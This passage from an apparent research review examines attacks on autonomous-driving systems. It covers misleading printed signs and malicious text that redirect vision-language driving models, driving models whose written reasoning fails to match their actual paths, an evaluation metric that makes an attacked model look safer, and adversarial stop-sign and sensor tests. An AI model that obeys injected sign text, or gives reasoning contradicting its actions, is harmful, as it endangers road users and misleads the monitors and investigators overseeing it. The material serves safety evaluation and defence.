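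Clearly written malicious instructions had little effect, and the average path error was slightly lower with them than with neutral text. In the sign study, models did follow deceptive text, but that study used different models and the text reached them by a different route. A simple program that cleaned up the text before the model read it cut the success rate for changing the model's reasoning from 83.6% to 42.8%. These rates may not describe Nvidia's current model, because Alpamayo 1.5 already has a successor, Alpamayo 2, which *ReactBench-AD* (2026) tests alongside it.

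### When the reasoning and the path disagree

A written explanation could let a person or a program notice a mistake, but only if the explanation matches what the car is about to do. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found only a weak correlation between changes in reasoning and changes in path. Large changes in one often came with small changes in the other.

The mismatch also occurs without an attack. Manalu and colleagues examined scenes in which a model wrote that it would move left or right. AutoVLA's path ended on the stated side in 187 of 202 scenes from one dataset, but Alpamayo 1.5's did so in only 71 of 155, no better than chance. Part of Alpamayo's low score may come from the measurement, because its reasoning often describes a small nudge within the lane, and on a left bend, a car that nudges right still ends up further left. Even so, someone reading its explanation would learn almost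 nothing about which side the path would end on.

The researchers also rewrote the models' reasoning while keeping the images the same. This changed Alpamayo 1.5's path at most about a fifth as much as blanking its cameras did. For AutoVLA and another model, ORION, deleting the reasoning or replacing it with meaningless filler had a larger effect than changing its content. The presence of text in the expected place seems to matter more to these two models than the content of that text.

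Other tests gave conflicting results on how much influence the reasoning has. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) found that inserting contradictory reasoning, such as a reason to brake hard or accelerate, left Alpamayo 1.5's path almost unchanged as long as the model had camera images or a record of its recent movement. *VLADriveBench* (2026) found that inserted reasoning about braking shortened the Alpamayo models' paths, reasoning about accelerating lengthened them, and altered reasoning could cause crashes in simulation.

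The images probably explain much of the difference. *VLADriveBench* used CARLA, whose artificial scenes look unlike the real-world recordings on which Nvidia trained Alpamayo. For this reason, the paper treats the effects it reports as upper bounds. The model seems to rely mainly on the images when they are clear and familiar, and more on the text when they are not. This would be a drawback in fog or unusual traffic situations, where developers hope that reasoning will help most.

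Some of the mismatch between these systems' reasoning and their actions follows from their design. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes systems that produce reasoning and a path from the same visual features without making the path depend on the text, partly because long written reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving* (2026) found that in eight of the ten models tested, the mismatch arose when the model generated the action, not in the reasoning. Training for more accurate paths does not necessarily fix the mismatch. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) found that the models with the best path predictions were among the most likely to give reasons that contradicted their actions.

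When the reasoning and the path are only weakly linked, an attacker who corrupts only the reasoning may not change the driving. But sensible reasoning is then poor evidence of a safe path, both for a monitor in the car and for someone investigating a crash. Comparing the two directly is difficult to automate because, as *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) explains, the reasoning often refers to things in the scene, such as a parked truck, while the path is a list of coordinates. A monitor has to work out where the truck is before it can tell whether the path goes round it.

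### Missing paths that improve the score

A language model that writes its driving path as text can also produce invalid output, such as an unfinished list of coordinates or a sentence where the numbers should be. Liao, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *RoboDriveVLM*, counted such outputs in an open-loop test with 5,689 recorded frames. They simulated six kinds of sensor problem, including fog, darkness and motion blur, and five kinds of text-input problem, including missing words, distracting conversation and malicious text.

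The language-based models performed fairly well under the sensor problems. Motion blur raised UniAD's collision rate from 0.13% to 1.18%, but DriveVLM's only from 0.29% to 0.38%. (The researchers had to rebuild DriveVLM from its published description.) OpenEMMA's collision rate hardly changed under any sensor problem, but this may be partly because the model depends little on its camera. It uses only one front image, along with the car's recent speed and curvature, and its collision rate was already 0.58% with clean data.

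Errors in the text did more damage. Character errors raised DriveVLM's average path error from 0.69 to 1.83 metres and doubled its collision rate to 0.59%. Missing words raised the collision rate of the camera-only version of RoboDriveVLM, the researchers' own model, from 0.18% to 1.10%.

When given malicious text, the full version of RoboDriveVLM, which also uses lidar and radar, failed to produce a valid path in 2,916 frames, or 51% of the total. The usual calculation of the collision rate leaves such frames out, so the attack seemed to make the model safer, with a rate of 0.10% compared with 0.14% for clean input.

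Liao and colleagues therefore propose a measure that adds a penalty for invalid outputs:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{c_{\text{corrupted}}}{c_{\text{clean}}}\left(1 + \frac{n_{\text{invalid}}}{n_{\text{total}}}\right)$$

Here $c$ is the collision rate among valid paths, $n_{\text{invalid}}$ is the number of invalid outputs and $n_{\text{total}}$ is the number of frames. A result above 100% means the model did worse than with clean input. Penalizing invalid outputs is an improvement, but the penalty is too mild because it can at most double the score. RoboDriveVLM scores 100.95% under malicious text, which suggests almost no change, although the model had no path for half of the frames.

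The true collision rate depends on what the car does when the system produces no path. Over all frames, the rate would have been about 0.05% if none of the missing paths had led to a collision, and more than 51% if all of them had. A real car might stop, or it might briefly follow its previous plan, which would usually be harmless after one missing output but not after a long series. Reporting the number of missing paths alongside the collision rate would be clearer than merging them into one score, and would make real improvements easier to recognise. For example, when the researchers adapted RoboDriveVLM to the test conditions, invalid outputs under malicious text fell from 2,916 to 32.

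Late output can have a similar effect to missing output. Teymoorianfard and colleagues found that the time Alpamayo 1 needed rose almost in proportion to the length of its reasoning. If a car waits for the reasoning to finish before updating its path, longer reasoning delays braking.

### Does this matter only for cars that rely on one model?

Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving systems, considers the printed-sign attack a problem only for cars that rely solely on a vision-language-action model for sensing and control. The company told Ismail (2026, *Research Shows How Self-Driving AI Can Be Hijacked*) that its own system combines several AI models with mathematically provable safety limits. One part proposes a route, another checks it, and a third supplies an alternative if the check fails. For a simple braking decision, the system can take one vote each from the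 camera, radar and lidar. Radar and lidar do not read printed words, so a misleading sign should affect at most one of the three votes.

Public information about deployed cars partly supports this reply. An unnamed source at a self-driving company told Ismail in February 2026 that no production car was yet controlled solely by a vision-language model, and Waymo describes a separate layer that checks each planned path. Neither the sign study nor the comparison of Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD tested a car with such safeguards, so their success rates should not be read as rates for robotaxis.

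But the reply is inadequate, because a language model can influence a car's route even if the car doesn't rely solely on it, and a separate check stops only the errors it is designed to detect. Radar and lidar can reveal that someone is standing in the way, but not that an empty street is one-way or that a sign telling the car to turn has no authority. Mobileye has a partial answer, since its system also uses maps and data on how other vehicles have behaved, and could give less weight to a new sign that other drivers ignore. That works better on a busy road than on one where few cars with the system have passed since the sign appeared.

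A safety check that responds to a bad plan by stopping the car may leave it blocking traffic. The check offers weaker protection if it uses the same cameras as the model, because both may then make the same mistake. This is a particular concern for driverless cars without radar or lidar, such as Tesla's taxis, whether or not they use a language model.

Mobileye's statement describes how its system is built but gives no results from testing it against misleading signs. Fernandez and colleagues, whose work BMW partly funded, call for physical tests on a closed course. Such tests would need to use a complete car with its separate checks switched on, and record both where the car drives and what its language model recommends.

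## How well does a perception error predict what the car does?

A perception error poorly predicts what the car does. Attacks have made a detector miss a stop sign in most images without changing how the car drove. Yet a change to the camera images that barely affected a model on recorded data led to a collision on a real street. The outcome depends on how long the error lasts, where on the road it happens and how the rest of the driving system responds to it.

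### Stop signs that the detector missed and the car obeyed

Early researchers measured an attack by the share of images in which a detector failed to report an object. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether such failures changed what the car did. They took five combinations of a published attack and a detector, all designed to hide a stop sign. The most effective made its detector miss the sign in 71% of images on average, and the least effective in 5%. The researchers then fed the detectors' results into a complete modular driving system in a simulator. None of the five combinations caused a stop-sign violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph (40 to 56 km/h), in ten runs at each speed.

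The main explanation is object tracking, which links detections from one image to the next. A typical tracker adds an object after the detector has reported it in a few consecutive images, and removes it only after the detector has missed it in a set number of consecutive images. The planner therefore still treats the object as present during shorter gaps in detection.

This makes occasional misses nearly harmless. If a detector misses a sign in 70% of images, and each miss is independent, the chance of missing it in six particular images in a row is about 12%. For 40 images in a row, it is less than one in a million. Wang and colleagues tried both six and 40 images among their tracker settings. In their simulations, the tracker had always registered the stop sign before the car reached the last point at which it could brake in time. One detector, for example, still reported the altered sign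 in 90% of images at the distance where a car travelling at 30 mph had to decide whether to brake.

The 71% figure also overstates the attack's effect on the detector. It is an average over distances of up to 45 metres, but this detector never reported even a normal stop sign from more than 20 metres away, so much of the apparent success came from distances at which it would have missed the sign anyway. Between 10 and 20 metres, it reported the altered sign slightly more often than the normal one.

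Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) had earlier found a similar result in *SoK*, a survey of research on attacks against driving systems. They simulated three stop-sign attacks in 45 combinations of speed (10 to 30 mph), light and weather. All three were highly effective against the detector, but two never caused a violation and the third did so only at 10 mph. At that speed, the car took so long to cover the last few metres that the tracker deleted the sign.

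Tests of the whole driving system were rare at the time. Shen and colleagues surveyed 53 papers and found such tests for only a quarter of the attacks and defences. For attacks on camera object detection, the most studied kind, the share was 7%. In comparable research on drones, every attack study tested the whole system. Opinion in the field had also shifted back and forth. A 2017 paper concluded that there was no need to worry about attacks on object detection in self-driving cars, but researchers demonstrated successful attacks on detectors within a year.

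### Why the first result was no proof of safety

Wang and colleagues then showed that an attack designed for the whole driving system raised the share of runs with a violation from zero to about 70%. The original attacks had failed partly because their designers had tried only to fool perception, without accounting for the rest of the system.

The reassuring result also depended on the settings of the simulated car. The researchers repeated one of the original attacks at 35 mph with three tracker settings and two levels of braking. The car never ran the stop sign when it could brake hard, at 6 m/s², but it did so in up to half of the runs when it braked gently, at 3.4 m/s². Gentle braking, which passengers prefer, has to start earlier, so the car has less time to register the sign.

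The result did not hold for pedestrians either. Wang and colleagues tested a published attack that hides a person from the detector, without adapting it to the driving system. The simulated car hit the pedestrian in 47% of runs. Averaged over three detectors, the rate rose from 7% at 25 mph to 53% at 30 mph and 80% at 35 mph. The stop-sign results alone would suggest that the tracker prevents these collisions.

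The simulation may have made the tracker look better than it is. The researchers filmed printed signs outdoors and measured how often each detector reported them at each distance. The simulator then deleted detections at random to match those rates. On a real approach, consecutive images are very similar, so a detector that misses a sign in one image is likely to miss it in the next. Long runs of misses, which cause a tracker to drop an object, should therefore be more common on a real approach than in the simulation.

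### The test of four commercial cars

The same research group later tested sign recognition in four commercially available car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024, *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*). To protect the manufacturers, the group says only that the four are among the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. Two of the cars could recognise stop signs and three could recognise speed limits.

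The researchers had no access to the software in the cars, so they used two publicly available detectors to prepare altered signs with three published methods. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign, method and detector, driving three times for each. The car displayed the correct sign every time in 28 combinations and never displayed the stop sign in the other two. The attacks therefore had a success rate of 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced them.

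Both successes involved the same car. The results in the original papers gave little indication of which attacks would work. The two methods that succeeded had reported success rates of 19% and 46% when transferred to an unfamiliar model, while the method with the best reported rate, 90%, failed on all four cars. The paper that introduced that method had also described a successful test on a commercial car, but did not name the car's model.

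The two averages measure slightly different things. The 51.6% figure is based on images in which research detectors made an error, while 6.7% is the share of drives in which a car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. The drop is due partly to the change of target and partly to the stricter definition of success.

The tests also gave the cars many more chances to recognise each sign than they would have had in traffic. For safety, the researchers drove at only 5 mph on the roof of a car park. At that speed, a car that starts 50 metres from a sign takes about 22 seconds to reach it, compared with just over three seconds at 35 mph. Three drives per combination are too few to rule out occasional successful attacks, since an attack that works half the time would fail on all three drives in one case out of eight.

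The paper estimates that its findings apply to at least a third of the cars with sign recognition sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because it counts all sales of all five brands, although the researchers tested only one model from each of four brands. The tests also recorded only what appeared on the display, so they do not show whether a car would have braked.

### How sign memory changes the odds

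Wang and colleagues found that many of the failures probably occurred because some cars store the signs they detect. They showed each of four cars a normal sign for one to three seconds, removed it, waited for up to a minute and then drove past where it had stood. Three of the cars still treated the sign as present. Those three had stored the sign's type and position, and they cleared the entry only after passing that position. An ordinary tracker usually drops an object within about three seconds of losing it.

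With this kind of memory, an attempt to hide a sign has to work whenever the car could store the sign, because a single correct detection defeats it. But if the car detects a false sign even once, the false entry stays in memory until the car has passed the sign.

If $p_i$ is the chance that the attack works at moment $i$, and the $m$ moments are independent, the two probabilities are

$$P_{\text{hide}} = \prod_{i=1}^{m} p_i, \qquad P_{\text{false sign}} = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{m} (1 - p_i)$$

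If the chance of a perception error is 50% at each of five moments, the car misses the real sign 3% of the time but accepts the false one 97% of the time. The table compares the two results at other error rates.

| Success at each of five moments | Hides a real sign (needs all five) | Creates a false sign (needs any one) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 90% | 59% | More than 99.9% |

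An attack's average success rate per image is a poor predictor of what the car does, because an attack that works on 50% of images can be almost certain to fail overall or almost certain to succeed. The average also doesn't show when the attack works. An attack that never works in the first half of the approach and always works in the second also averages 50%, but it can't hide a sign that the car has already stored.

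Wang and colleagues applied a version of this calculation to published attacks on research detectors, using normal driving speeds. When the attacker knew the detector, three methods for hiding stop signs had average success rates per image of 48% to 87%. Allowing for memory reduced these to between 5% and 45%. When the attacker did not know the detector, allowing for memory reduced the average from 39% to 13%, which is close to the low rate in the commercial cars. One method could either hide a sign or create a false one. When the attacker knew the detector, hiding worked about three times as often per image, but with memory, the false sign succeeded 88% of the time and the hidden sign 45%.

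Assuming that moments are independent probably exaggerates the contrast. The sign, the light and the detector hardly change during one approach, so an attack that works at one moment is likely to work at the next. If the result at the first moment determined all the later ones, a 50% rate at each moment would give both kinds of attack a 50% success rate. The results from the commercial cars suggest that outcomes were strongly linked. All three drives gave the same result in each of the 30 combinations, which would be surprising if each moment were a separate coin toss.

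Memory also can't be the whole explanation, since it helps only if the detector recognizes the sign at least once. The car that failed to display the altered stop signs had sign memory, while the one car without it displayed them correctly every time. The detector in the car without memory may have differed more from the research models used to prepare the attacks.

A design that protects a car from missing a stop sign can make it more likely to act on one that does not exist. This asymmetry matters more for safety than the exact percentages. Wang and colleagues tested only hidden signs on the commercial cars, so the low success rate of 6.7% is not evidence that false signs would be equally ineffective.

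### When another module overrules the model

Tracking and memory act on the output of a detector, which an end-to-end system may not have, but most research agents for end-to-end driving run some conventional software after the neural network, and this can also change the outcome. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* tested complete agents from the public CARLA leaderboard without changing their code or settings. Three agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, drove past an altered surface in the simulator. The attacker knew the neural network but not the rest of the agent, and could not affect the satellite positioning.

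Attempts to make the car stop worked against all three agents. Attempts to steer it off course misled the neural networks in TCP and NEAT, but the cars stayed in their lanes. On a straight road, for example, TCP's network planned a left turn, but the car kept driving straight.

TCP and NEAT both contain a rule that compares the direction of the planned path with the direction of the next point on the route. If the two differ too much, the agent overrides the network and steers towards the route point. When the researchers switched off this rule in TCP, the same attack took the car out of its lane. In NEAT, the attack failed even without the rule, probably because of how the controller turns a path into steering. When the researchers bypassed both networks and fed in a constant left turn, the cars still stayed in their lanes as long as the rules were active.

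The researchers calculated from the routes in one simulated town that the rule alone makes a steering attack on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations. Testing only the network would overstate the danger in those locations.

But the rule was not a security measure, and it does not protect against a needless stop, because a car that stops can still be pointing in the right direction. The rule can also cause errors in ordinary driving, because the direction to the next route point may be wrong when the car has to steer around an obstacle. And the simulator supplies a clean series of route points, which a real car may not have.

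The evidence is limited to two locations in one simulated town. The researchers also turned off the simulator's lighting effects on the altered surface, which made the attack easier than it would be outdoors. Still, the tests with and without TCP's rule used the same network, location and altered images, so the rule alone explains why the car left its lane in one case and not the other. Bench2Drive's default controller could hide a badly wrong plan in the same way.

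### From recordings to a full-size car

The studies so far mostly show large perception errors with little effect on driving. In *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Weil and Stocco (2026) moved from recorded data to a real Volkswagen Passat and found that the opposite also happens. They studied 72 non-adversarial perturbations of camera images and lidar data, including noise, blur, rain, snow and missing data.

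The researchers tested an end-to-end camera model based on DAVE-2 and a modular system that uses lidar to detect obstacles and plans a path around them. They first applied each perturbation to a recording of about two minutes and measured how the output changed. They then drove the car at 20 km/h on a 450-metre public street while a computer altered the live sensor data before it reached the driving system. The street had bends, no lane markings and parked cars that partly blocked the lane.

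On recordings, the camera model was measured by the average squared change in its steering command, and the lidar system by the share of normally detected objects that it still detected. The table compares these results with what happened on the street.

| Perturbation | Average effect on recordings | Result on the street |
|---|---|---|
| Camera: filter that keeps mainly fine detail | Steering error 0.10 | Collision after 96% of the route at the highest strength |
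| Camera: coarse pixels | Steering error 0.10 | Turned too sharply after 72% of the route at the highest strength |
| Camera: digital raindrops | Steering error 0.80 | Completed the route at the highest strength |
| Camera: contrast adjustment | Steering error 0.65 | Completed the route at the highest strength, with very unsteady steering |
| Camera: digital snowflakes | Steering error 2.66 | Steered too erratically to start, except at the lowest strength |
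| Lidar: random noise | 94% of detections remained | Collision after 10% of the route |
| Lidar: fewer measured points | 74% of detections remained | Completed the route |

On the recording, the filter that led to the collision changed the steering command by at most about a fifth of a turn of the steering wheel. The digital raindrops changed it by up to three-fifths of a turn but did no visible harm on the street. Anyone who had used the recordings to decide which of the two to investigate would have wrongly picked the raindrops.

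Errors on recordings still gave some indication of which perturbations would make the car fail. The digital snowflakes, which caused the largest steering error, also prevented the car from driving at almost every strength. Across all camera tests, the rank correlation between steering error and failure on the street was 0.56. For lost lidar detections, it was 0.40. These moderate correlations can help testers decide what to examine first, but they are too weak to establish that a system is safe.

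Lambertenghi and colleagues also compared the five settings that caused the largest steering errors on recordings with the five that failed most often on the street, and found no overlap. The correlation is more informative than this comparison because they drove almost every setting only once. Each of those settings had a failure rate of either zero or 100%, and many more than five tied for the highest rate.

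### Why a small error can end in a collision

One reason is that a recording leaves out feedback, which can enlarge a small steering error on the street. The consequences of an error also depend heavily on where it happens. The camera model's failures clustered in five places, mainly around the bends and beside parked cars. A steering error that is harmless on an open stretch could cause a collision a few seconds later, but an average over two minutes of recorded driving gives both moments the same weight.

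Some failures came with little warning. Before the car with the fine-detail filter collided, it had strayed no further from its usual path than it did in a successful drive with a weaker version of the filter. With several other perturbations, the car drifted more and more before it failed. A monitor that tracked growing deviations might have caught those failures but would probably have missed the collision with the fine-detail filter.

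The lidar collisions seem to have had a different cause. Even in the worst case, the system detected 94% of vehicles within five metres, but in some drives parked vehicles disappeared for a few images and then came back. Lambertenghi and colleagues suggest that these brief gaps were enough to disrupt the planner. In the stop-sign simulations, tracking had bridged such gaps. A detection rate of 94% can therefore be harmless in one system and dangerous in another, depending on what happens when detection fails.

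About two-fifths of the camera perturbations that the researchers tried on the street caused a failure at some strength, compared with about four-fifths of the lidar perturbations. This difference does not show that the end-to-end model was safer than the modular system, because both the disturbances and the tasks were different. The camera model controlled only the steering, at a fixed speed, so braking failures were not possible.

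A single drive per setting is also weak evidence about any one perturbation. The car with the fine-detail filter might have completed the route on a second attempt. The general mismatch is more convincing because it appears in many perturbations and in both driving systems. All the drives were on the street where the researchers trained the camera model, though in a different season and with different parked cars. The model might well have failed more often on an unfamiliar street.

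### Digital rain and real rain

Perturbations added digitally can affect driving differently from real ones. Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested the camera model in real sun glare, with real raindrops, with mud on the windscreen and on a wet road, three times in each condition. It completed only one of these 12 drives, compared with all three in normal conditions. With real raindrops it failed every time, after 35% to 61% of the route, although it had coped with digital raindrops at the highest strength.

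The real-weather drives used a longer route, which may explain part of the difference. But real raindrops also bend light, move and change the view in ways that a simple digital overlay doesn't reproduce, so a model that passes a test with artificial rain may still fail in real rain. The digital and real results agreed more closely for sun glare. At most strengths, digital glare made the model turn too little in a bend, and in real glare the car hit something on all three drives.

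A digital attack may likewise weaken outdoors, or real glare or dirt may add to its effect. The street tests don't show which is more common, because none of the perturbations was an attack.

### How far simulation can stand in for the road

Full-size tests are slow and expensive, and nobody can responsibly stage a collision with a pedestrian, so researchers need to know which simulator results hold on the road. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared four ways of testing the same small car on indoor tracks, with both an end-to-end and a modular driving system.

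The first kind of test simulated the real car and its sensors. In the second, the real car moved around the track, but its driving system received simulated images. The third used the real car and real sensor data with virtual obstacles blended in, and the fourth replaced the virtual obstacles with real ones. The researchers matched the tracks and obstacles as closely as possible so they could attribute differences in driving to the type of test.

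Pure simulation made the car's behaviour look more consistent than it was. Using a real car made its movements more realistic, but the images were still artificial, and the artificial images mattered more than errors in simulated movement. Blending virtual obstacles into real sensor data came closest to the fully real tests and reproduced failures that the other two methods did not. This is encouraging for attack research because a virtual pedestrian can appear in front of a real car without putting anyone at risk.

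The car was a small model on tracks a few metres across, so the ranking might change at 50 km/h, where tyre grip and brake delays matter more. But the differences between real and simulated images will remain with a bigger car.

To measure how well a simulator reproduces an attack, Shen and colleagues compared a detector's results for one altered stop sign in 20 real drives with its results in a similar simulated scene. The average correlation was 0.75, which they consider good enough for security tests. The result reasonably supports using the simulator to study this attack. But the comparison covered one type of sign and only the detector's output, and did not test whether the simulated car then brakes as a real one would.

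Gao and colleagues left CARLA out of their tests of turning because a model can overfit to the simulator's game-like images and small number of scripted scenes. An agent trained and tested in CARLA also never encounters real images, and the change from artificial to real images was the larger source of error in the small-car tests.

### Which findings apply to end-to-end systems?

Component tests can overstate the danger, because later parts of the system may ignore or correct an error. They can also understate it, because a small error may occur at a bad moment, persist, or grow as the car moves. For end-to-end systems, the evidence that these tests understate the danger is more direct. The camera model on the Volkswagen was a small end-to-end system that only steered, and its results on recordings did not reliably predict how it drove.

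The reassuring stop-sign results are harder to apply to end-to-end systems because they depended on a tracker or a sign memory with fixed rules for when to forget an object. UniAD tracks objects inside its network, and other end-to-end models use several recent images, so they may also cope when an object is briefly missed. But nobody can tell by inspecting such a network how many misses it tolerates. A developer would have to test this by hiding an object for different lengths of time and checking whether the car still brakes.

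A network that keeps a stop sign in memory after one clear view may also keep a false one. An attack that creates a false sign might therefore need to work only briefly, while one that hides a real sign should have to work the whole time the sign is in view. The tests of memory covered only conventional sign recognition, so it is an open question whether end-to-end systems behave this way.

Overrides can protect an end-to-end system if the developer has placed a rule or controller after the network. The leaderboard tests show this, as TCP and NEAT both plan paths with a neural network. The network alone does not provide this protection. A rule about direction also will not prevent a car from stopping in a live lane, which all three agents did.

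Recordings may still be useful for comparing versions of the same system. Wang and colleagues' comparison of benchmark scores cites research by Waymo in which errors on recorded data and failures in closed-loop driving fell together, in a regular pattern, as the company trained related models with more data and computing power. The pattern did not hold between models with different designs. It may be unreliable even within one design, as the retrained versions of openpilot in *Lao Siji* showed. All of these comparisons used ordinary driving, so they don't show whether a version that looks more robust to an attack on recordings will also be safer when it drives.

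## What do events on public roads show?

The US regulator NHTSA has investigated failures of driving systems in glare, at red lights and beside school buses. Its summaries of these investigations do not mention anyone deliberately misleading a car's sensors, but the failures, some of them fatal, show what can happen on real roads when a system gets its surroundings wrong. People have also interfered with robotaxis on purpose, most visibly in San Francisco in 2023, when protesters immobilised them with traffic cones.

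### Six US investigations

The figures below come from NHTSA's documents, except those for openpilot, which come from *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3* (Lambert, 2026). Avride develops driverless cars.

| Subject | Action by NHTSA | Crashes | Injured | Killed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla FSD in poor visibility | Moved to a deeper engineering analysis in March 2026 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
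| Needless braking by Teslas | Closed in June 2026 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Traffic violations by Tesla FSD | Opened in October 2025 | 14 | 23 | 0 |
| Avride cars hitting vehicles and objects | Opened in May 2026 | 16 | 1 | 0 |
| openpilot and stopped or slow vehicles | Opened in September 2026 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| Waymo cars passing stopped school buses | Recall under review since November 2026 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

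The summaries of the Tesla and Waymo investigations do not mention manipulation. In the Avride and openpilot cases, NHTSA is examining whether the systems themselves failed to respond to other vehicles.

Six investigations can't establish that nobody has ever caused a crash by misleading a car. NHTSA's database lists 4,194 investigations into vehicle defects of every kind, and police files, court cases or foreign records could describe an attack that NHTSA never examined. Because NHTSA's defect investigators look for faults in vehicles rather than for attackers, they might also correctly identify a software weakness without ever learning that someone had exploited it.

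Even a complete search would leave some doubt. Suppose investigators checked every crash in $N$ miles of driving, found none caused by an attack, and would have recognised a share $q$ of such crashes. A standard statistical rule then puts the highest plausible rate, with 95% confidence, at about

$$\lambda_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{qN}$$

For 200 million miles, the limit is 1.5 crashes per 100 million miles if investigators recognise every attack, and 15 if they recognise one in ten. The rule also assumes that the future will resemble the past, which is doubtful because someone could decide to start attacking at any time.

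### Could a crash report reveal an attack?

NHTSA's Standing General Order, a federal rule, requires companies to report certain crashes if a Level 2 or driverless system was on within 30 seconds of the impact. Companies must report serious crashes within five days of learning about them, and other crashes involving driverless vehicles monthly. Serious crashes include those in which someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag deploys, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist.

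These criteria concern the outcome of a crash, not its cause. A company could describe suspected interference in its written account, but only if it noticed the interference, and it can ask NHTSA to keep the account confidential. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) points out that redactions in the federal records limit what the public can learn about such crashes.

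Some crash reports arrive late or not at all. According to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*, Ford learned of one fatal crash from a social media post two weeks afterwards, and of another when federal investigators called a month later. Tesla did not report a fatal crash from November 2023 until June 2024. It also told NHTSA that gaps in its data made relevant crashes hard to identify, and NHTSA believes these gaps may have led to under-reporting. Lambert could not find one of the five openpilot crashes in the public data.

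The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates major transport accidents, wants new Level 2 cars to notify their makers of reportable crashes automatically. It also wants the cars to record whether their driver-assistance system was available and switched on, what alerts it gave and which faults it registered (NTSB recommendations H-26-2 and H-26-3). Such data can settle some disputes. After a fatal crash in which a Tesla drove into a family's home in Texas, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

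But the recommended minimum does not include camera images, and a misled system may register no fault because it appears to be working normally. An investigator would need the recorded images, and would have to suspect an attack before examining them closely. An altered object at the roadside might still be there when the police arrive, but a brief disturbance of the camera might leave no trace outside the recording. Operators of driverless fleets have a better chance of discovering an attack than private car owners because their vehicles record a lot of sensor data.

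### Production cars in controlled tests

Security researchers have misled production cars since at least 2019, when Tencent's Keen Security Lab made a Tesla on Autopilot steer into the lane for oncoming traffic. Tesla replied that this was not a realistic concern because a driver can override Autopilot at any time, but a driverless taxi has no driver to do so.

In 2020, the security company McAfee reported that a 2016 Tesla had read a 35 mph speed limit as 85 mph and begun to accelerate. The car used an older camera system from Mobileye, and a newer version did not make the same mistake. The same year, researchers at Ben-Gurion University in Israel showed that a Tesla would slow down for a pedestrian who was not there.

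These tests prove that someone can mislead the kind of car people drive. They do not show how often an attack would work in traffic, because the researchers chose the place, the time and the approach. The cars also used older driver-assistance software with separate perception components, not end-to-end models. When Wang and colleagues tried altered signs on four newer commercial cars, almost all attempts failed.

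### Cones and blocked robotaxis

The protesters with the traffic cones belonged to a group called Safe Street Rebel, which opposed the expansion of driverless taxis in San Francisco. In July 2023, they immobilised cars from Waymo and from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. A car typically stayed where it was until somebody removed the cone. Waymo called the protest vandalism.

The protesters needed no knowledge of machine learning because they relied on the cars' caution, much as an attacker could exploit the overcautious planning rules that Wan and colleagues found in Apollo and Autoware. In most respects the cars behaved as intended, since driving off with an unexplained object in front of the sensors would be worse than stopping. The protest is good evidence that people will interfere with robotaxis if it is easy, but poor evidence that they would try to make one crash. The protesters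 wanted publicity, and each had to approach a car in person.

Stopping a car can also put its passengers at risk. In 2024, two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo and harassed the woman inside, who could not make the car drive away. Stopping for the men was correct, and more accurate perception would not have helped her.

### Glare, fog and dust

Tesla's FSD is supposed to warn the driver when poor visibility affects its cameras. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, it gave a warning only immediately before impact or not at all. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla has been working on an update since June 2024. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes.

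When NHTSA began the engineering analysis, it added six more incidents that it described as potentially related (NHTSA (2026)). An engineering analysis is the last stage before NHTSA closes a case or seeks a recall. On 2 July the agency sent Tesla 24 requests for information, including one for records related to an internal document about radar, which Tesla began removing from its cars in 2021. 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese summary of Electrek's reporting, puts the number of cars under investigation at about 3.2 million.

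These crashes are the closest accidental parallel to an attack that blurs or blinds a camera. The image deteriorates, the car does not detect the problem, and it hits something a clear image would have shown. However, an attack on the camera alone would still let the driver see the danger. The fatal crash also happened before Tesla widely released its first end-to-end version of FSD in early 2024, so it is weak evidence of how the current design performs.

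### Stopped vehicles in the lane

The openpilot crashes show how much harm can follow when a car does not respond to an obstacle at all. In February 2026, a Toyota with a comma.ai device hit a police car stopped in the left lane of a Louisiana highway with its warning lights on. Two people in the back of the Toyota died. According to IT之家's *第三方后装智驾闯大祸* (2026), a Chinese account based on TechCrunch's reporting, the device was running FrogPilot, a modified third-party version of openpilot. NHTSA believes modified software may have played a part in other crashes too.

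Openpilot is one of the few systems that researchers have attacked in tests and that ordinary people also drive with. But the crashes are only partly comparable to an attack that hides an obstacle. Comma.ai warns that stationary vehicles can affect openpilot's performance. It also limits how hard the software can brake, so the car might not have stopped in time even if the model had detected the police car.

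Ford's hands-free BlueCruise system had the same kind of failure in two fatal crashes in 2024. In one, the car hit a stationary Honda on a motorway in San Antonio and killed the Honda's driver. The NTSB (2026) concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the system contributed to both crashes. This finding is perhaps the most relevant to deliberate attacks, because a driver who trusts the car too much will react just as slowly whether an attacker or an ordinary software error has misled it.

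### Needless braking and a junction in Maryland

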